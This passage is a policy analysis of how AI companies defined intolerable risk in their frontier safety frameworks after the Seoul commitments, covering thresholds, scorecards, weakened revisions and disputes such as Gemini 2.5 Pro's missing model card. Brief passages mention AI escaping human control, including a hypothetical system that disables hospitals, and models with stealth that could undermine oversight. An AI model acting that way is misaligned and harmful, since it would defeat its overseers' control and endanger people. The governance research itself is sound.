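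The third view also does not easily explain why the companies kept the power to set risk thresholds in Seoul. Governments could have claimed that role without waiting for any experiment. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and Raman and colleagues say that industry cannot set risk tolerances alone. They cite a 2024 survey of AI experts in which 51–78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

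Companies and governments could still set thresholds before they fully understood the risks. Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a wide margin of safety. For models whose weights will be released publicly, they suggest a limit as low as halfway to the ability of a human expert. Yet many of their own thresholds are vague. A model crosses the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as technical manuals, and they define "substantial" only as greater than detectable. The team had expert advice and was working nine months after Seoul, but it often settled for vague wording, which is evidence for the third view.

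### Nuclear power was new too

At the Paris session, some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, two methods for estimating the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Analysts assign a probability to each step and combine them, so they do not need a long record of meltdowns.

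The history of nuclear power supports both sides. It shows that an industry can estimate the chance of a disaster before many have happened, but the method for doing so came well after American utilities began running reactors in the late 1950s.

Jackson and colleagues also doubt that the method transfers easily to AI. It works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system may fail. Large language models operate in open-ended settings, their reasoning is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. Much of the danger also depends on who chooses to misuse a model and how well their targets defend themselves. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that many potential harms from frontier AI have neither happened nor been meaningfully imagined, so nobody can draw up a complete list of them.

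The nuclear comparison is more useful for showing that choosing a limit is separate from estimating a risk. At the Seoul summit, a company could have said that it would accept no more than a 1 in a million yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths, even if it had no way to calculate that chance. Not knowing how to estimate the risk kept companies from checking a model against such a limit, but it does not explain why none of them stated one.

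The best argument against stating a limit nobody can check is that it has little use. Under the Seoul text, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which would have pushed companies towards thresholds based on capabilities, since they could at least test those. But if a company had stated a limit on risk anyway, the public would have known what it was aiming for, and it would have been harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

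### Risk estimates in 2026

More than two years after Seoul, researchers still have no agreed method. In a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Each source of evidence has a weakness. Test scores show whether a capability exists but not how likely anyone is to use it, incident reports are biased and seldom specify what AI contributed, and experts struggle to give sound judgements without prior data. The baseline is also becoming harder to establish, because fewer attackers will be working without AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise calls AI risk modelling nascent.

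Some researchers have started to quantify AI risk anyway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps, from choosing scenarios to adding up the estimated harm, and Anterola and colleagues applied them to cyberattacks. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. They assumed illustrative values for attack volumes, success rates and the effect of restricting access.

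They compared their estimate with a limit of $1 billion, taken from a Californian law. The estimate scales directly with the baseline, so the confidence interval alone gives a range from about $14 billion to $136 billion, all above the limit. Even if defensive uses of AI cancelled all the added harm from simpler attacks such as phishing, about $18 billion would remain. A very uncertain estimate can therefore still show which side of the limit a risk is on, if the risk is far enough from it. When access was limited to vetted customers, the estimate was much closer to the limit, and whether it exceeded the limit depended on the assumptions.

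Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is flawed, because the Californian figure applies to a single incident, whereas nearly three-quarters of their total comes from large numbers of small crimes. Whether a year of petty fraud is as intolerable as one disaster of the same cost is again a question about values. They did not base their proposed threshold on the dollar figure. Its lowest level is a capability test that triggers extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a fixed computing budget.

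For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. Existing tests mainly cover planning and parts of the work of enhancing a pathogen. No agreed tests measure how far AI helps with stabilising or spreading an agent, although these stages have the gravest potential consequences. If the terms were left open mainly because knowledge was missing, definitions should become precise in cybersecurity sooner than in biology. The view that companies simply wanted to postpone the dispute gives no reason to expect that order.

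## How companies defined intolerable risk in their safety frameworks

At Seoul, governments let each company define intolerable risk for itself. A company's published definition gives the term real content only if an outsider can apply it to a model or an event and work out what the company has promised to do. The optimists' case for open wording depends on most companies passing this test, because nobody can compare definitions that have no fixed meaning. Critics expect companies to publish documents but keep the important terms vague.

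### Who published a framework

In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, covered all 20 signatories.

| What the company had published | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document | 2 | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
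| Neither | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Magic and Nvidia signed after the summit, so ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework. An earlier copy of METR's index shows 11 frameworks and lists Nvidia among the companies without one. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the French company Mistral had still not published a framework by June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology.

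Some companies published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts Google DeepMind as the third of the leading companies to adopt one. Google DeepMind's own page, *Frontier safety*, dates its first version to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The other nine companies published after the summit. The deadline set at Seoul probably prompted some of those frameworks, though some of the companies might have published anyway.

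At the deadline on 10 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories by its own standards. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so even those that published on time had not clearly defined intolerable risk.

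### Common elements and shared dangers

METR compared the 12 frameworks on nine elements in December 2025. All 12 companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Three of them, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, do not set capability thresholds, although setting thresholds was the central promise at Seoul. Nvidia may be able to argue that it kept this promise, because the commitments also allow other kinds of threshold and the company scores hazards by their likelihood, severity and observability.

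Several companies also left out part of the promise to stop. Eight set conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment, but only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do both, and Cohere does neither. Linos and Pegram's findings on human rights institutions suggested that companies would keep firm promises and neglect optional ones, but some signatories neglected firm promises too.

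Companies agree much more on which dangers to watch. Eleven of the 12 frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and ten cover cyberattacks, or eleven if Cohere's concern with malware counts. Eight cover some form of autonomy, such as AI that escapes human control or automates AI research. Meta became the ninth in April 2026, when it added loss of control.

The Seoul commitments name none of these dangers, and the shared list seems to come from the companies that adopted policies first. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies, which already addressed biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. Later companies could copy the list from those policies.

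Companies agree less on how much help a model must give before it crosses a threshold. For weapons, Anthropic's May 2025 policy sets a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful" assistance compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind, in its September 2025 version, asks whether a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft's "high" level requires a "meaningful uplift" to someone with, for example, a science education.

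These descriptions are more specific than the Seoul text because they identify a kind of attacker, and some also include a baseline. OpenAI's baseline is especially useful because it stays fixed when a competitor releases a new model. But if an outsider ran a trial and found that novices completed 30% more steps with a model than without it, the words "significantly" and "meaningful" would be too vague to show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

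### Scoring the frameworks

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, such as whether a company states, at least in words, the greatest risk it will accept in each area. Scores run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, with 25% for a sketchy treatment and 50% for a moderately detailed one. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

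One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance. Two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies. The researchers weighted each criterion by its importance and gave equal weight to four areas of risk management. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Lowest and highest | Median | Best practices combined |
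|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 8–34% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall, one point ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere scored lowest. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and nearly all the others were below 10%.

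No company states severity and probability together, such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None documents how it arrived at the level of risk it accepts, and almost none mentions seeking outside guidance on it.

The thresholds meant to put the tolerance into practice also rarely include numbers. OpenAI has one of the few numerical thresholds, which covers AI that improves AI. A model crosses it if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Outsiders can understand this threshold but would need OpenAI's internal data to check it. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to bypass them.

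Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to proceed with a model, with six scoring 75% on this. OpenAI, for instance, gives its leadership responsibility for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Readers can therefore learn who will judge whether a risk is acceptable, but not how much risk that person would accept.

The frameworks are also weak on outside scrutiny. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators, and seven scored zero on internal audit. This fits the expectation that companies would do little about the Seoul provisions on outsiders, which were optional.

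The study has several limitations:

- It assesses documents and not conduct. A company with good private practices and a short framework scores badly, and one that ignores a detailed framework scores well. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report on evaluation results that it had promised.
- It rewards the presence of a commitment more than its quality. A company could score well with a capability threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous.
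- The criteria come from a risk management standard that several of the same researchers had proposed earlier in 2025. They adapted it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and describe it as aspirational, so low scores partly show how far companies are from what SaferAI advocates.
- SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%.

Rankings also depend on what an assessor counts. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this assessment, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it looked beyond the frameworks. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-. The panel used SaferAI's categories, so its agreement that all the frameworks are weak is only partly independent evidence.

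None of these limitations weakens the finding on risk tolerance much. Anyone can check whether the 12 documents attach a probability to a level of harm, and the result doesn't depend on how SaferAI weighted its criteria.

The scores also help to separate ignorance from reluctance. By copying each other's best practices, companies could reach 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted governance methods that already exist, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, the missing methods support the view that nobody knew how to define intolerable risk, but the gaps in governance do not, because a company can appoint a risk officer or commission an audit without any new science.

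### One attack under six definitions

Suppose a small group with little training uses an AI model to make a known chemical weapon. The attack kills 500 people, seriously injures 300 more and causes $500 million in damage. Only some AI companies have committed to preventing this kind of harm.

| Company and document | Harm the company is concerned with | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | Large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage | Yes |
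| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Listed outcomes, including the spread of known chemical weapons to low-skilled groups | Only if the model "uniquely" enabled it |
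| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | "Severe harm", without a definition | Impossible to tell |
| Cohere, Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code | Apparently not |

The attack does not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but that definition counts grave injuries as well as deaths, so the attack would have qualified if 1,500 more people had been badly hurt. OpenAI also requires safeguards once a model can meaningfully help novices make known chemical weapons, and a model that helped this group might well have crossed that threshold. Companies use their definitions of severe harm to decide which capabilities to track and how to set the thresholds that trigger action.

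The answers change again if the same number of people die because an AI system escapes its operators' control and disables hospitals. Anthropic's compliance framework covers loss of control. xAI lists loss of control as one of its two main risks, but its figure covers only malicious use, and Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent tolerance for loss of control. Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, excludes autonomy, radiological and nuclear risks from its framework because it considers the research immature, so neither this scenario nor a dirty bomb that killed 500 people would count.

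If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's figure for deaths is at least 20 times xAI's and 40 times Anthropic's. Its figure for economic damage is at least 200 times theirs. The companies also weigh money against lives differently. xAI's figures equate one death with $10 million of damage, while OpenAI's equate one death or grave injury with about $100 million. The companies probably did not intend these ratios, which suggests that they picked round numbers without deriving them from a common method.

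The lowest figure comes from the compliance framework Anthropic wrote for a Californian law. Anthropic's older voluntary policy uses capability thresholds. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, but according to the Future of Life Institute, the April 2026 version of the voluntary policy has no threshold for them. Readers therefore have to consult both documents, which list different risks, to learn what Anthropic considers intolerable.

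### Competitors as the baseline

Several companies reserve the right to judge their own risk by how much it adds to the risk from competitors. Stelling and colleagues found such marginal-risk clauses in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government for regulation.

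Google DeepMind added a clause of this kind to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) in September 2025. The clause lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors in deciding whether a release is acceptable. The company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Meta's definition of a threshold has a similar effect, because a model that only matches a rival's does not "uniquely" enable an attack.

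The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a second company protects few people by withholding an equivalent one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Problems arise when several companies reason this way, as in the earlier example of ten releases, and Stelling and colleagues think companies may need to coordinate to avoid them. A marginal-risk clause also makes a threshold harder to check. To tell whether a company has kept its commitment, an outsider needs to know what the company's model can do, what the best comparable model can do, and how well the comparable model's safeguards work.

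Critics of the Seoul text predicted exceptions for competitive pressure, and these clauses are the clearest confirmation in the frameworks. Ignorance does not easily explain them, because a company has to estimate more quantities to apply a relative limit than an absolute one.

### Revisions that made commitments less precise

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both removed details. If definitions were maturing, one would expect each version to be more exact than the last.

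| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, speed-up of AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind, who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
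| xAI, outside tests of safeguards | A commitment to have them | No commitment, though xAI "may" give vetted testers unredacted documents |
| xAI, informing law enforcement | A commitment to notify "immediately" | xAI "may notify" |

Google DeepMind's February 2025 version mentioned a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress only as an example, but this gave outsiders something to measure against. The September version refers to "historical rates", which could mean any period. Over time, that period could come to include years in which AI had already accelerated research, and a model would then need to achieve a greater speed-up to cross the same threshold.

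Google DeepMind (2025) described the new definitions as sharper and said they would identify the critical threats that need the strictest treatment. The September version did explain at greater length how the company assesses risk. But it also dropped the cyber benchmarks, giving up precision the company already had, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that terms were vague because measurement was poor.

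xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August. The main change was from "would" to "may" in many of its promises. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds that xAI left out of the final version. In July, between the two versions, it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The sequence fits the critics' suspicion that companies move a limit when a model reaches it, although it does not establish why xAI made the change. xAI still has some numbers, but it introduces them as thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize".

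Companies can also easily keep loose commitments. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, the same status as Anthropic's and better than OpenAI's. SaferAI's study had given the same framework 5% for its safeguards, the lowest score of the 12.

A company may have good reasons to revise a framework, such as learning that a threshold was in the wrong place. It may also keep stricter rules internally than it publishes. The public reasons promised at Seoul would help outsiders judge whether either is the case, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. They contrast this with Anthropic, which gave extensive reasons in February 2026 for a revision that removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

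Frequent revisions make it harder for outsiders to check a company's framework, even when the company explains the changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. To hold Anthropic to a threshold, outsiders must first establish which version applied when it released a given model.

Later versions have reversed some of these losses. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that appear before a model reaches the most critical thresholds. In 2025 the company set no conditions for accepting the risk that a model might undermine human control, because it regarded its approach as exploratory. It now sets them for models that show a certain level of stealth and awareness of their situation. Under the 2025 version, a risk was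 acceptable "if, for example," the company judged that its safeguards were good enough. The company deleted "for example" in 2026, so the conditions that had been examples became requirements.

Those requirements still depend on the company's own view that the remaining risk is "acceptable". Google DeepMind kept the marginal-risk clause and a note that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement overall, but with a thin governance section and little external accountability.

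Meta published a new framework the same month. It adds loss of control and covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. These criteria make it clearer why Meta includes some dangers and leaves out others. They also exclude the gradual harms, such as large-scale discrimination, that Raman and colleagues wanted to count as intolerable. xAI had not replaced its August 2025 framework by June 2026.

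The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. It still advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

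## What happened when companies reached or changed their own limits

When a term that was left open starts to matter, a company and its critics may agree on a meaning by arguing from the shared text, or each may keep its own reading. If the term was left open out of ignorance, the company itself should have trouble telling whether it has reached a limit. Google and Anthropic, which both signed the Seoul commitments, each faced this situation between March 2025 and February 2026.

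### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "deploying"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025) that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House, under a G7 code of conduct and in Seoul. A week earlier, a Google DeepMind spokesperson had told them that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

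On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that this was a limited, "experimental" release meant to collect feedback, and that the card would follow when the model went into production. But TIME pointed out that Google had by then opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google released the documentation in stages.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published |
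|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, without a model card |
| 16 April | A short model card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | A 17-page update with results of specific evaluations, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them |
| Late June | A longer report |

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Press reports counted 60 signatories, but the online copy of PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. The signatories were MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused Google of releasing the model without the transparency required by paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, and quoted the promise to assess risks "before deploying". They also rejected the "experimental" label, writing that a frontier system anyone on the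 internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

The parliamentarians asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with dates. Google DeepMind answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes the company as saying that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. But the company told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the March release.

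The Seoul text does not define deployment, so both readings of the word were possible. On the parliamentarians' reading, Google deployed the model on 25 March, while Doshi's account was that the launch that mattered for documentation was still to come. The commitments require a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said that it had run its safety tests before the release, and if so, it met that requirement on either reading.

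The commitments set no deadline for publication. Companies promised to "publicly report" what their models can do and where they fall short, and to provide "public transparency" about how they carry out the other commitments. A card published three weeks after release therefore misses no deadline, although it comes too late for anyone who wanted to know the risks before using the model. The parliamentarians understandably treated the common practice of publishing on launch day as part of the promise, though the text does not mention it.

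The complaint under paragraph VIII was stronger because it did not depend on either point. In that paragraph, companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google was free to answer that no government had taken part, but for months it gave no answer, even when Nolan and Kahn asked directly. Its best defence would be that paragraph VIII calls for a general account of its procedures, not a statement about every model, and the wording also allows that reading.

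After the parliamentarians complained, Google disclosed when the British institute had received the model and named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This supports the defenders' argument that even a loose promise can embarrass a company into saying more, but the disclosure came five months after the release. Google had told Fortune in April that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and its position in August was much the same. Google did not define deployment in the replies that journalists quoted.

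The drafters could have specified in a sentence whether a public trial counts as deployment and how many days a company has to publish a report, and Google could have done so in its own framework. Neither decision required knowing more about AI risk, so gaps in the science explain little of this dispute.

That spring, OpenAI relied on the ambiguity of a different word, "frontier," when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, outperformed it on many benchmarks. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models. If the standard for "frontier" rises as models improve, a company can release a new model outside the commitments as long as it already has a better one.

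Other signatories had similar or worse records. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first card, and by late August xAI had not yet published one for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. He concluded that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and called for regulation.

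### Scoring the White House pledges

The parliamentarians and Google disagreed about a few words. Wang and colleagues had to interpret many more when they scored the voluntary commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House. They took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no questions from the commitments, but had to write their own criteria for a yes. For example, they answered yes to whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team if the company publicly identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

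Two researchers who had worked on the criteria each scored all 480 combinations of company and question independently, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues name ambiguity in the commitments as a core source of the disagreements.

The results varied widely from one promise to another.

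| What companies promised to do | Companies with adequate public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses of their models | 15 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
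| Support efforts to help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that suited them commercially. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score for reporting capabilities to market forces, since developers want customers to know what their models can do. Consistent with this, Google announced Gemini's benchmark results immediately and published its safety results later.

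Wang and colleagues scored every pledge but found the seventh exceptionally broad. In it, companies promised to advance safety research and privacy, protect children, and empower their trust and safety teams. Protecting children could mean monitoring how young children use a model or preventing it from producing abuse material. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers questioned whether promises this general mean anything.

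High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, still the best result on any commitment.

The range of models covered by the pledges also changed. In July 2023, the first seven companies' pledges applied to models more powerful than the industry's current best. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best. Under the July wording, a model could fall outside the pledges because a competitor had released a stronger one. A version of this problem later arose with GPT-4.1.

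It is also hard to attribute the good scores to the pledges. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 did much better than those that signed in September, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague wording in safety frameworks makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

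### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready in time.

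Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Protecting its models against theft by the best-resourced attackers is now among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

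One of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

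Anthropic also gave political and competitive reasons. It said that governments had moved slowly and put economic growth first, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the stricter safeguards alone. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

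The old policy may also have given Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this a perverse incentive, because the finding would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. An ambiguous threshold makes such a finding easier to avoid.

The higher safety levels in Anthropic's policy are a small-scale test of the optimistic view. Anthropic deliberately left them largely undefined in 2023, hoping to define them once it understood more capable models better. It had to persuade only its own staff and board, not rival signatories. Two and a half years later, they were still mostly undefined. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and it restructured the policy instead.

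Version 3.0 did not make the central terms more exact. In place of specified controls for future models, it calls for developers to make a "strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for harms such as existential threats, and leaves numerical definitions to the separate documents it writes to comply with laws.

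Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and it is clear that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic does not promise to wait in the case that worries it most, a close race against a careless competitor.

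Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments commits companies not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above their thresholds, with no exception based on what competitors do. Anthropic's Version 3.0 allows such an exception. Anthropic could find that systems such as its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and still go ahead partly because its own contribution is small. It would then have to publish its comparison with competitors and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, would have to approve the decision.

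Whether this would break the Seoul promise depends on terms the drafters left open. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, so it could treat only the risk it adds as intolerable, and a model that matched its rivals might then never reach its threshold. The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches if they publicly explain why. On a narrow reading, a company may change its methods but must keep the promise to stop. But the copy in AGORA describes the approaches that may change as those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise to stop in paragraph IV. On that reading, a company could revise even that promise if it explained why.

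Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, which contain the most specific international promise to stop developing a dangerous model. When it withdrew a similar promise of its own, it explained why at length but did not mention the Seoul commitments in its announcement. Williams and Freund do not mention them in their analysis either.

AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still thought it more honest to abandon a commitment openly than to break it silently later.

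Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, began with a negative view and became more favourable. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They argued that a pause would have credibly signalled danger, whereas reporting an unacceptable risk while still justifying release would attract less attention. They also noted that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework".

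In Anthropic's defence, Williams and Freund pointed out that the old promise had always been conditional. The first version had an exception for an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer, and the second extended it to any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people had still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, due every three to six months, because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

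Anthropic's account of its biological tests is good evidence that measurement was a real problem. The company also acted cautiously, introducing the relevant safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. A company that only wanted to postpone the question would have had little reason to do that, although Anthropic found the cost of these safeguards reasonable. Its objection to stopping alone while competitors continue is a separate matter, and would remain even with perfect measurements.

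### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI has also promised to halt development under some conditions. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for each danger it tracks. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified the standard those safeguards must meet.

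OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are adequate. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. The framework gives no outside body the power to approve or refuse a release.

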